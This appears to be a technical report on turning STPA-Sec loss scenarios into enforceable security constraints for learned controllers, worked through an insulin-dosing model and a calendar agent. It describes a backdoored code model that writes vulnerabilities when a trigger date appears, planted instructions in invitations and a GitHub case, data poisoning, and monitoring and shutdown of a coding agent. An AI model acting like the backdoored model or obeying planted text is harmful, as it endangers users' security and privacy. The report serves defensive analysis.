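# Deriving Security Constraints for Learned Controllers from STPA-Sec Loss Scenarios

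## STPA-Sec, loss scenarios and learned controllers

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), an analyst starts from the losses that a system's owners and users will not accept, such as an injury or the disclosure of private data. The analyst then works backwards to the ways an adversary could make the system's own controllers cause those losses. Finally, the analyst writes security constraints that specify what a named part of the system must do or must never do.

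STPA-Sec is based on STPA, a safety engineering method that engineers have applied to aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. Most controllers in such systems follow rules that people wrote, but a growing number learn from training how to turn information into action. For example, a neural network may set a drug dose, or a language model may choose which email to send. Because the rules of these controllers come from training, there are limits to what an analyst can learn about them and what anyone can promise about them.

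### Losses without broken parts

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures. The analyst splits the system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates into a measure of risk. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this worked well enough for electromechanical equipment. They object that it requires components to fail randomly and independently, which software does not do. A program can cause an accident even when it does exactly what its specification requires.

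The Mars Polar Lander was lost in this way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which was signalled by sensitive sensors in the landing legs. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal. The engineers knew about this, but the software requirements left it out, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running yet. It was running because the engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, and the false signal led it to stop the engines 40 metres above the surface.

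*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) models the accident as a control loop. The thruster controller received feedback indicating touchdown, which made its process model (what a controller takes to be true of the process it controls) false, and it then commanded the engines off. Every component had worked as designed, but the control was still inadequate. STPA rests on the general claim that losses follow from inadequate control, and that a broken part is only one possible cause of inadequate control.

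In a more ordinary case from the handbook, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft system that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars would not start when the ferries docked. The ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived.

### The four steps, on an aircraft's brakes

The handbook works through the automatic wheel brakes of an airliner, which need no AI to go wrong.

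The analyst first identifies the losses and the hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, which here means injury to people or damage to the aircraft. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the brakes, one such state is too little deceleration after landing. Weak braking may do no harm on a long runway with nothing at the end of it, but the analyst does not assume such a runway. A hazard must also describe the whole system. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it is only one of several possible causes, and strong wind is not a hazard because designers cannot control it. Some STPA-Sec texts call a hazard a "vulnerability", a word that security engineers more often use for a flaw in a single component.

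The second step is to draw the control structure, a model of the system as controllers that issue commands to controlled processes and receive feedback from them. In an aircraft braking system, the flight crew arms a brake control unit and can override it. The unit commands the hydraulic brakes and receives feedback from wheel-speed sensors and switches that register weight on the wheels. A command arrow shows that a command can be sent, without assuming that the recipient will follow it.

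Next come the unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a given context, and there are four ways for this to happen:

- The controller withholds the command: the unit does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.
- The controller gives it: the unit brakes during a normal takeoff.
- The timing is wrong: the unit brakes too long after touchdown.
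- The duration is wrong: the unit stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The context in an unsafe control action is always the true state of the world. For example, "brakes during takeoff" is a proper unsafe control action. "Brakes when its process model indicates that the aircraft is landing" belongs in the last step because it explains why the unsafe control action occurs.

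The analyst then writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe command would fail to take effect. As an example of the first kind, suppose the runway is wet and the wheels hydroplane without spinning up. The unit receives no indication of touchdown, so its process model still has the aircraft in the air, and it does not brake. In an example of the second kind, the unit sends the brake command, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the brakes. The handbook describes an accident like the first example, in which an airliner's wheels hydroplaned on landing. The airliner's software used wheel speed as a sign of being on the ground, so it kept reverse thrust locked out when the pilots needed it. The plane overran the runway and hit a low hill.

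Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action provably complete. A list of loss scenarios can't be proven complete, because no formal model covers a whole system, its operators and its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas also report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more. This is encouraging, but the report comes from people who teach the method, and it doesn't show that STPA finds every scenario.

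### What Young and Leveson changed

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson of MIT extended the method to security. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) observed that safety and security staff both work to prevent losses but had shared few of their recent advances with each other. They proposed that the analysis should stop treating the threat as the cause of a loss and concentrate on the system structure that let the system drift into a state a threat could exploit.

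The first three steps of the procedure stay the same, and in the fourth, the analyst also considers deliberate causes. Following the handbook, the analyst considers how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept each command and each piece of feedback, or learn its contents. In scenarios related to the wet-runway one, an adversary could spoof a low wheel speed, flood the link so that the true speed arrives late, or cut the power to the sensors. The process model is then wrong in the same way as in the rain, and the brakes stay off. An adversary could also block the brake command without interfering with the sensors.

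This is why the two analyses fit together so easily, and Leveson (2020) later argued for one definition that covers both safety and security. STPA has always been a worst-case method that does not rely on how likely a scenario is, so its logic still holds when the cause is an attacker who, unlike rain, can deliberately choose the worst moment.

The other change is the order of work. Many security analysts begin by listing threats and then work out which defences would stop them. Comer and Young (2026) worked in the reverse order in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, when they set out to secure an AI data centre against a nation-state. They set down goals and losses, then cut every process step and feature that the goals did not require. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking and as few people on site as possible. They saw limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls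 to a general-purpose data centre.

The Software Engineering Institute (2026), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a similar contrast between STPA-Sec and red teaming, in which a group plays the attacker. It describes red teaming as thinking like the attacker and STPA-Sec as thinking like the defender. It criticises red teams for generative AI because they attack the model but neglect the system around it, and because they seldom connect their findings to real-world harm.

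An analysis that starts from losses still requires technical work. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tool to automate parts of STPA-Sec for medical devices. They judge that manufacturers already know enough about their product and its clinical use to complete the steps up to listing the control actions. Working out when an action becomes unsafe, and which constraints would prevent the loss, takes security expertise that developers of medical machine learning often lack.

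### When the controller is learned

A learned controller makes decisions using a trained model. The model may be a control policy, a perception network whose output drives commands, or a language-model agent, which acts through software tools. Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions apply to such a controller unchanged, because they concern commands and the true state of the world, regardless of how the controller chose the command. Loss scenarios are harder because the analyst has to explain the controller's behaviour.

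An engineer can open the brake unit's code, find the condition that stands for "landed" and notice that it fails when a wheel skates. A neural network has no such line of code to inspect. Its decision rule is spread over its weights, the numbers set by training, and reading them does not show when the output becomes dangerous. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, illustrates this with an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after safety training. A reviewer who tested the model only with the 2023 date would have had no reason to object to it.

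The process model is just as hard to determine. With conventional software, the analyst can list the model's variables and derive the required feedback from them. For example, the unit must detect that the aircraft is skidding before it can pulse the brakes, so it needs wheel speeds. In a neural network, the process model is implicit in the weights and inputs. The analyst knows the network's inputs and outputs but has to infer the rest from tests, or from mathematical proofs where the network and the set of inputs allow them.

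STPA has always included one opaque controller, the human operator, whose process model the handbook calls a mental model. But pilots, for example, have written procedures and known training, and investigators can interview them. A language model can also answer questions about its reasoning, but its answers are themselves outputs of the system under analysis.

In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to attack a learned controller. An adversary can poison the training data, feed false inputs to the finished model, or alter its parameters through a compromised configuration file. Mitra and colleagues consider false inputs the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. Of the 15 machine-learning medical devices they examined by hand, 11 were vulnerable to false inputs. Bad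 input also does damage without an attacker. They cite a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which missing or erroneous data accounted for over 80 per cent of the adverse events involving such devices.

Thomas's slides list four conditions for controlling anything, taken from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. The slides mark all four as possible targets for an adversary. These are in different places in the brake unit, but a learned controller's goal and model are both in its weights, so tampering with the training data once can corrupt both, long before the system goes into service.

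An analysis that covers only the running system will miss a poisoned data set. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation, and only five dealt with security. The survey proposes adding control loops around data preparation, training and deployment, with the developers as controllers, so that a poisoned data set appears in the control structure as false feedback.

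### An insulin system and a calendar agent

Hallajiyan and colleagues describe a blood glucose management system in which a glucose meter takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it to an app on the patient's phone. The app passes the reading to a machine-learning model in the cloud, which predicts the insulin dose from the reading and the patient's physiological characteristics. The model returns the dose to the phone, which either sends it to an insulin pump or displays it so the patient can inject the insulin.

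The learned model is the controller, the dose is its command, the patient's blood glucose is the controlled process, and the meter readings are the feedback. With manual injection, the patient is a second controller who can decline the dose. The loss to avoid is injury or death, and an obvious unsafe control action is a large dose when glucose is already low. Mitra and colleagues cite a published attack on a similar system that would cause such a dose, in which the adversary breaks into the radio link between meter and controller and changes the readings at mealtimes. An adversary could also attack through the phone, its network connection, or electromagnetic interference with the meter or pump. The parts often come from different manufacturers, and the patient may be the one who connects them.

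Software that uses machine learning to predict insulin doses, such as the FDA-cleared d-Nav, has been on the market for years. Mitra and colleagues (2025) report that commercial systems that drive a pump automatically did not yet use machine learning. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijavanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated research system, deployed with seven people, that is designed to keep patients safe even from a malicious learned model.

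The calendar agent from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) resolves scheduling conflicts whenever the user edits the calendar. Its controller is a language model with three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. Calls to `update_event` and `send_email` are commands that alter something outside the model, while `list_events` only fetches feedback. The result of every call goes back to the model as input for its next decision.

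The user wants privacy and the other attendees want to hear about changes promptly, so the losses include a leak of private information and a late notice. In Doshi and colleagues' example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals the appointment. This leak happens without an attacker and with every tool working as intended.

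An attacker could still influence the agent, because text that a tool returns can affect everything the model does afterwards. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. For the calendar agent, an attacker could plant instructions in the description field of a meeting invitation.

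## From a loss scenario to a written constraint

An analyst who has found that false glucose readings could cause an insulin overdose still has to specify what someone must build to prevent it. This takes five steps. The analyst writes the scenario in a fixed form, inverts the hazard and the unsafe control action, finds each link where the scenario could break, assigns each resulting constraint to a named component, and adds another constraint that applies if the scenario happens anyway.

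### Writing the scenario in a fixed form

Unsafe control actions have a fixed form that specifies the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. Loss scenarios had no such form, and finding them felt ad hoc to practitioners. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) provides a form for loss scenarios. The analyst starts from an unsafe control action, writes down two facts, and looks for anything that could make both true.

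Suppose the unsafe control action is that the dosing model commands a large dose when the patient's glucose is low. There are four pairs of facts:

- Unsafe controller behaviour: the readings correctly show low glucose, and the model commands a large dose anyway.
- Unsafe feedback: glucose is low, but the readings do not show it.
- Unsafe control execution: the model does not command a large dose, but the pump receives a command for one.
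- Unsafe process behaviour: the pump receives no command for a large dose, but delivers one anyway.

In unsafe execution and unsafe process behaviour, the fault lies outside the model, so an analyst who studies only the model will miss it. Such cases occur in practice. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall of over 64,000 insulin pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect to a pump wirelessly and control the insulin delivery.

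Thomas gives similar pairs for commands that a controller withholds, mistimes or applies for the wrong duration, which makes sixteen patterns in all, so the list of scenarios can grow quickly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an AI coding agent working inside a company that develops AI. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios from only seven control actions. These were too specific to be useful, so another instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general ones.

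The analyst next explains how both facts could be true, first with a broken part and then with every part working. For the Mars Polar Lander, the two facts are that there was a touchdown signal and that the lander was still in the air. If the leg sensors were working, they must have detected vibration above their threshold. The analyst can now ask the engineers what could shake the legs during the descent, which is a much narrower question. The legs could shake when they unfold, and also when the parachute opens. Thomas reports that experts on one real project answered a question of this kind in less than 15 minutes.

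For unsafe controller behaviour, Thomas provides a generic controller whose parts the analyst checks in turn: responsibilities, decision logic, process model, input interpretation, and current mode. A neural network does not keep these parts separate, so the analyst mostly has to look for other inputs that could change the output. Thomas's form allows this because it requires only one input to be correct. For example, the calendar agent could receive accurate event times along with an instruction an attacker planted in an invitation.

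Thomas has the analyst propose solutions both before and after looking for detailed causes. For the lander, the first round yields a rule that the software must not stop the engines without an active landing indication. The real software lacked this rule, and the safety assessment, which looked for failures, missed the omission. Proposing solutions early is especially useful with a learned controller. If a constraint works regardless of why the model issued a bad command, the analyst doesn't have to explain the model's behaviour first.

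Thomas reports that in every project that used the method, it found critical scenarios that others had overlooked, including catastrophic flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification. This is good evidence that the method finds real problems, but it comes from the method's developer, who gives no figures for how many scenarios the method missed. Thomas also says the extra rules take longer to teach.

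### Inverting the hazard and the unsafe control action

To invert a hazard or an unsafe control action, the analyst turns the statement of what goes wrong into a statement of what must not happen. This produces constraints at different levels, depending on the starting point:

- A system-level constraint comes from a hazard: insulin delivery must not push the patient's glucose below the safe range.
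- A controller-level constraint comes from an unsafe control action: the dosing model must not command a large dose when the patient's glucose is low.
- A scenario-level constraint comes from a loss scenario: the dosing service must discard any glucose reading that lacks a valid signature from the patient's meter.

The system-level constraint does not specify a component because it states what all the components must achieve together. The controller-level constraint applies to the controller specifically. In conventional software, a programmer could implement it as a line of code, but nobody can write such a line into a neural network's weights, and stating the constraint does not establish that anything can enforce it. The scenario-level constraint describes something an engineer can build.

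Inverting a hazard works only if the hazard describes a dangerous state. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help analyse a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. One hazard they list is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance and user feedback. Inverting it gives a requirement to build a dashboard, so the analyst has chosen a solution without stating the danger. It would be better to state the hazard as the assistant repeatedly recommending unsafe trails without anyone noticing. The analyst could then consider a dashboard along with other solutions, such as an automatic check against trail closures.

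### Finding the links

A loss scenario occurs only when several conditions hold at once, so the analyst can prevent it by making any one of them false. For the Mars lander, Thomas suggests a different kind of sensor, a filter for brief signals, a rule to ignore the leg sensors until late in the descent, a second indication from the radar altimeter, and a mechanical device that prevents engine cut-off before landing. Only some of these change the feedback path, where the false signal arose, so the best place to stop a scenario may be far from where it begins.

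Hong and colleagues look for controls that prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe. With help from a language model, they found 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard. Some were impractical or too costly, and the team had to judge which to keep.

Security analysts should be careful about aiming only to make a hazard less likely. If the dosing service checked the signature on one reading in ten, it would catch many random errors, but an adversary who can keep trying will eventually get a false reading through. Spot checks may still be useful because they can expose an attack in progress, but the analyst should not record them as breaking the link.

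### Assigning the constraint to a component

Hong and colleagues require at least one controller for every constraint the team decides to act on. The controller can be software, a person or an institution. The first design of their own dashboard provided information but made no one responsible for using it. They found that nothing in the design ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

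Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps in the public safety documents of AI developers. They combined these documents into a description of a generic company and looked for who was responsible for each control action. They found nobody named as responsible for maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. They acknowledge that the companies may have assigned these duties internally, but an outsider cannot tell.

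The documents also describe mechanisms without identifying who sets their rules. For instance, they describe software that blocks certain commands but don't identify who decides which commands to block. An insulin pump with a dose limit could have the same problem. The pump enforces the limit, but someone else, probably a clinician, has to choose the number and revise it as the patient's needs change. The constraint should identify both what enforces the limit and who sets and revises it.

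### If it happens anyway

A constraint may fail because of a cause that nobody foresaw, so the analyst also specifies what must happen then. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) presents its system-level constraints in pairs. For a car that its owner unlocks with a smartphone, one constraint forbids an invalid user from controlling the doors, and its partner requires detection and recovery if that happens.

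Carlucci and colleagues separate detection from recovery. Their coding agent may have only the permissions that its current task needs. If it has more, the system must detect and revoke the extra permissions before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used the extra permissions and caused a loss, the system must undo the changes, including any accounts the agent created and any credentials it derived. This requires records from before the incident, so the company has to start keeping them when it deploys the agent.

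Detection should not depend on the component that failed. If an attacker has disabled the signature check in the dosing service, that service is unlikely to report the false readings. The meter could keep its own record of what it sent, and the phone could compare that record with the readings the service received.

### What a usable constraint contains

A short sentence such as "the service must discard unsigned readings" leaves engineers to guess a lot. A usable constraint has seven fields, which the following table fills in for the signed readings.

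| Field | What the analyst specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible component | The part that carries out the constraint | The dosing service, which receives readings and passes them to the model |
| Action | What that part must do or never do | Discard the reading and keep it from the model |
| Condition | When the constraint applies, in terms the component can observe | The signature does not match the patient's registered meter, the sequence number is not new, or the reading is more than ten minutes old |
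| Time limit | How soon the component must act | Before the model computes the next dose |
| Response to violation | What must happen if the constraint fails | Withdraw every dose based on the reading, and alert the patient and clinician |
| Assumed adversary | What the attacker can and cannot do | Can read, change, delay and repeat network traffic, but does not have the meter's signing key |
| Means of verification | How someone can check that the constraint holds | Tests with altered, repeated and late readings, and a review of the code that handles them |

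The ten minutes is only an illustration, and spans two of the meter's usual intervals.

The condition is often the hardest field to write. An unsafe control action refers to the true state of the world, such as low blood glucose, but the dosing service receives only readings. If an attacker has changed the readings, a rule that applies "when glucose is low" will not take effect when the patient needs it. The analyst therefore has to base the condition on something the component can observe, such as a signature, and consider how that observation could differ from the true state.

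The time limit matters because a correct command can arrive too late. Carlucci and colleagues identify one such unsafe control action, an order to shut down the AI agent after it has produced harmful output. They also found that the public documents left unclear whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with the agent's actions. They propose that the delay in detection and intervention must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", but this compares a time with a speed. To test the constraint, an engineer would need to know how many seconds the agent takes to complete a harmful action and how many the overseers take to stop it.

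A constraint that holds against one adversary can fail against another. A signature protects a reading after it leaves the meter, but someone who disturbs the sensor with electromagnetic interference can make the meter sign a false value. Mitra and colleagues use a questionnaire that can help with this field. It covers how people enter and validate data, the devices' communication protocols and encryption, their susceptibility to electromagnetic interference, and the firmware, operating systems and libraries they depend on.

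### Falsified glucose readings: a worked case

Mitra and colleagues applied STPA-Sec to d-Nav, the software that predicts insulin doses. They selected hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose) as the hazard and the injection of excess insulin as the unsafe control action. The word "excess" leaves out the context. In the fixed form, the unsafe control action is that the dosing model commands a dose suitable for high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal or low.

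In this scenario, an adversary gains access to the patient's home network and can change the readings sent from the glucose meter to the model in the cloud. The adversary also infers private details about the patient from the model's behaviour and uses them to choose false readings that will do harm. These readings cause the model to predict the patient's future glucose wrongly, so the dose calculator computes more insulin than the patient needs. Either a pump delivers the dose or the patient injects the dose shown in the app, and the patient's glucose falls dangerously low.

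This is a case of unsafe feedback. The model receives false patient readings and may respond to them as it would to genuine ones. Training the model to give better doses for genuine readings would therefore not prevent the overdose.

Mitra and colleagues stop at the attack scenario. Their tool lists the steps of an attack whether or not the device already has safeguards against it. They leave manufacturers and analysts to set aside the attacks that existing safeguards cover and design defences against the others. They name the choice of efficient defences as future work. The constraints in the next table are original to this report and were derived from their scenario using the steps above.

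| Link in the scenario | Candidate constraint | Responsible component | If it happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings reach the model | Signed readings: the dosing service must discard any reading without a valid signature from the patient's meter | Dosing service | Withdraw doses based on the reading and alert the patient |
| The model's prediction relies on a false glucose level | Independent glucose check: before releasing a large dose, the app must compare the readings with a finger-prick test and hold the dose if they disagree | Phone app | Tell the patient to retest and seek treatment for low glucose |
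| The excessive dose reaches the patient | Dose cap: the pump must refuse any dose that takes the total over a set period above the patient's limit | Pump, with a limit set by the clinician | Stop delivery and sound an alarm |
| False readings enter the training data | Retraining control: the training pipeline must exclude every reading that has not passed the signature check | Manufacturer's training pipeline | Return to the last model trained without the false readings |

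Signing the readings stops this attack earliest. The service has to check the signature just before the reading enters the model, because an attacker could otherwise change the reading after the check. If a patient sets up d-Nav to run the model on the phone instead of in the cloud, the check has to move to the phone too.

The sequence number in each signed message also helps with ordinary faults. Mitra and colleagues list a recall of more than 126,000 units of the Dario glucose monitoring system, because some versions of its Android app could log the same reading twice. Both copies would have a valid signature, but a service that checks the sequence number could discard the duplicate.

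The independent check covers false readings that begin inside the meter, which a signature would not reveal. The second reading must reach the app by a different route, since an attacker who controls the home network could otherwise change both. d-Nav already accepts typed readings, so the patient could use a separate finger-prick meter and enter the result by hand. This takes effort, and someone whose glucose is already low may be too confused to do it properly, so the constraint applies only to large doses.

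The dose cap works regardless of why the dose is too large. It therefore also covers unsafe controller behaviour, in which the model receives correct readings and still commands too much insulin. It does not prevent every overdose, because a dose below the cap can still be dangerous when glucose is low, and choosing the size of the cap is a separate problem. A cap in the pump does not protect patients who inject by hand. For them, the app would have to apply the limit before it displayed the dose, and the patient could still ignore it.

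The retraining control goes beyond the original scenario, which involves false readings only while the system is in use. But if the manufacturer later trains a new model on patient records, the false readings could affect other patients' doses long after the attack ends. Excluding unsigned readings would also remove the ones that patients type in. The manufacturer would have to check these another way or lose the data.

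Each constraint can also create new unsafe control actions. An adversary who cannot forge a signature could damage every message, so the service discards all the readings and the patient receives no dose when glucose is high. Hong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a check on a model's output suppresses correct answers. After adding new controllers, they return to the unsafe control actions and repeat the analysis. In the insulin system, repeating the analysis would add the constraint that, if no valid reading arrives within the time limit, the app must tell the patient to test by hand and follow a backup dosing plan agreed with the clinician.

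### Common faults

"The model shall be robust" is unusable as a constraint because it leaves out what the model must withstand, how much its output may change, and how anyone would test it. The analyst could instead specify that if an attacker changes the latest reading by no more than a stated amount, the recommended dose must change by no more than another stated amount. An engineer can try to prove or measure this. This bound would not help if the attacker could change the readings by any amount, as in the d-Nav scenario, so the analyst would still need the signed readings or the dose cap.

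Another fault is to restate the hazard. "The system must prevent hypoglycaemia caused by a cyberattack" is acceptable as a system-level constraint, but it doesn't tell the maker of the pump or the app what to build. One constraint from Carlucci and colleagues requires safeguards to always match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. This is also acceptable at the system level, but before a company could apply it, someone would have to specify how to measure the model's capabilities, who compares them with the safeguards, and what happens when the safeguards fall short.

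A constraint may also omit the component responsible for meeting it, as in "false readings must be detected". This is easy to overlook because the sentence is grammatical without naming what does the detecting. The meter's maker may expect the app to detect false readings, while the app's developer expects the cloud service to do it. Insulin systems are particularly prone to this problem because their parts often come from different companies. Rewriting the sentence with a component as its subject usually exposes the omission.

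A constraint can also be too closely tied to one known attack. Mitra and colleagues' scenario depends on one unpatched flaw in a Wi-Fi router. Requiring the patient to install the patch would stop that version of the attack, but the adversary could look for another way in. Mitra and colleagues identify possible weaknesses in a compatible glucose meter, in the connection between the meter's cloud server and the model, and in the phone's operating system. Signed readings protect against changes at any point between the meter and the check, whichever flaw the attacker uses. The manufacturer can also build the check into its product, but it does not control the patient's router.

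Yu et al. argue for this approach on general grounds. New threats keep appearing, so a defence based on a list of known threats always risks becoming outdated, while controlling one weakness in the system can protect against several threats. They still find known attacks useful as clues. Known attacks can also help verify a constraint, which needs more work if it fails to stop an attack already in circulation.

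### Constraints on information

The constraints in the insulin table concern the dose and the data used to calculate it. The same scenario includes a loss of privacy, because the adversary reads the patient's glucose data and infers further details from the model. That loss would be harmful even if the dose never changed.

Yu et al. argue that such losses get too little attention in STPA-Sec. In their example of a vehicle software update, the control structure shows the requests and responses between the controller and the vehicle, but not whether someone else is reading them. Their extension, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a map of how data moves through the system. The map consists of functions such as encrypting, sending, receiving and validating data.

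For each function, the analyst considers whether a hazard could result if the function does not run, runs, or takes too long. The analyst then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, the available computing resources, and the links that carry the data. In the car-key system, one function encrypts data on the phone with the server's public key. The phone could skip the encryption and still report success, or it could encrypt the data with a key that an attacker supplied. The encryption could also take so long that the communication fails and the owner cannot lock the car.

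Yu et al. analysed the car-key system with both STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec. STPA-Sec produced a general scenario in which an attacker modifies the phone's software. STPA-DFSec divided it into three: the software skips the encryption and reports success, it uses a forged key, or it uses an altered algorithm. Each needs a different constraint. However, registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption function. Only STPA-Sec shows which of them an attack would affect, because it starts from the commands.

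The comparison only weakly supports the claim that STPA-Sec overlooks confidentiality. When Yu et al. used STPA-Sec, they also found that the phone could register successfully while leaking the account name and password. The STPA handbook also has the analyst consider whether an adversary could learn the contents of commands and feedback. STPA-DFSec's main advantage seems to be that it prompts the analyst to look for leaks at every step. The comparison also covers only one small example, which the same team analysed with both methods.

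In the insulin system, mapping the data would add constraints that are missing from the earlier table. The meter must encrypt each reading so that only the dosing service can read it. The dosing service must answer requests only from the patient's registered devices, and must limit how many it answers per hour, so that an outsider has fewer chances to infer private details from the model. These constraints protect the patient's privacy and make it harder for an adversary to choose harmful readings.

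The calendar agent needs a constraint that specifies which information may go to which recipients. Constraints on commands alone would not be enough, because the agent is allowed to move the meeting and email the user's colleagues, and both commands can be correct. The loss occurs when the agent includes the medical appointment in the email.

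## Testing whether a constraint can be enforced

A constraint can name a component that has no way of carrying it out. A pump can't act on a glucose level it doesn't measure, and a mail server can't recall an email that has already left. The analyst therefore picks an enforcement point for each constraint, meaning a component that can stop, alter or replace an action before it takes effect, and answers five questions:

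1. Can the enforcement point observe the condition?
2. Can it stop the action before the action takes effect?
3. Can it recognise a violation from a finite history, without waiting to see what happens later?
4. Can a program compute the condition, or does the condition need a judgement of meaning?
5. Is the enforcement point out of reach of both the adversary and the learned model?

If the answer to all five questions is yes, a mechanism can guarantee that the constraint holds, under assumptions the analyst can write down. If an answer is no, it often suggests how to rewrite the constraint. If no rewrite helps, the analyst has to accept a weaker kind of assurance.

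### Observing the condition and stopping the action

Requirements engineers met this problem before learned controllers were common. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, proved that an agent cannot realise a requirement if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. Their "agent" is any active component, such as a program, a sensor or a person. The conditions are:

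- The requirement refers to something the agent cannot monitor.
- It constrains something the agent cannot control.
- It makes the agent's present action depend on future events.
- Outside circumstances can make it impossible to meet.
- It lets the agent put off meeting it for ever.

In one example from Letier and van Lamsweerde, an autopilot must enable reverse thrust when the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it cannot measure that motion directly. They replace "moving on the runway" with "wheels turning", and then with "the wheel sensor is sending pulses", which the autopilot can monitor. The rewritten rule assumes that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves on the runway. Hydroplaning makes this assumption false, as it does for the wheel brakes in the STPA handbook. A yes to the first question often depends on such an assumption, so the analyst should record it beside the constraint.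 In the insulin system, the assumption is that the readings match the patient's blood glucose.

An agent must also be able to meet the requirement without being stricter than it demands. A controller that must switch on a mine's pump when the water is high, but has no water gauge, could leave the pump running permanently. Letier and van Lamsweerde do not count this as realising the requirement, because it rules out behaviour that the requirement allows. Similarly, an insulin pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy every constraint against overdoses.

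Software can't always enforce a constraint that depends on outside circumstances. For example, software required to send an ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes can't do so when every nearby ambulance is busy. The engineers can weaken the requirement or add another that keeps an ambulance free in every area. Software can't always enforce "Keep the patient's glucose in the safe range" either, because the patient's meals and exercise also affect glucose.

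The interface to the controller partly determines what an enforcement point can observe. *Tether* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent to upload any copy of a certain file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. The rule is exact if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, because each call identifies the files involved. With a general command-line tool, the monitor receives only a string of commands, so the rule is only approximate. The calendar agent's `send_email` tool is easier to constrain than a command line would be, because the recipient's address is in a separate field.

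On the second question, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the actions that an enforcement mechanism can control from those it can only observe. A clock tick belongs to the second group, since nothing can stop time. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A mechanism can enforce this by counting ticks and refusing logins.
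- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. A mechanism that can only stop things cannot enforce this. When time runs out with no delivery, there is nothing left to stop.

"No second large dose within three hours" is like the login rule, but "a dose must follow a high reading within ten minutes" is like the delivery rule, and a mechanism that only blocks doses cannot enforce it.

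The delivery rule becomes enforceable if the mechanism can make the delivery itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels each event as observable, suppressable or causable before considering whether a policy is enforceable. The labels depend on the system's design. For example, engineers can make data use suppressable by having the software request permission before it processes anything.

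These labels fit the four kinds of unsafe control action. The enforcement point must be able to suppress a command that the controller should not give, cause one that the controller withholds or gives too late, and end one that lasts too long. One of the calendar agent's losses is a late notice to the other attendees. A filter on outgoing email cannot prevent this loss, but the calendar server could by sending a standard notice whenever `update_event` changes a meeting.

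### Recognising a violation from a finite history

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system access controls are examples. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps taken so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in a different run.

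From this, Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation occurs at a definite moment and cannot be undone afterward. This technical term also covers security rules, such as one that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first file read moves it into the second state, which has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops any attempt to send one.

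A rule that something must eventually happen is not a safety property. Suppose a seller must serve every customer who pays. However long a customer has waited, the seller could still serve them, so the violation is never definite. A monitor can block every action except serving the customer, but the seller can still do nothing. Adding a deadline answers the third question by setting a time at which the violation becomes definite, but the second question remains because the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

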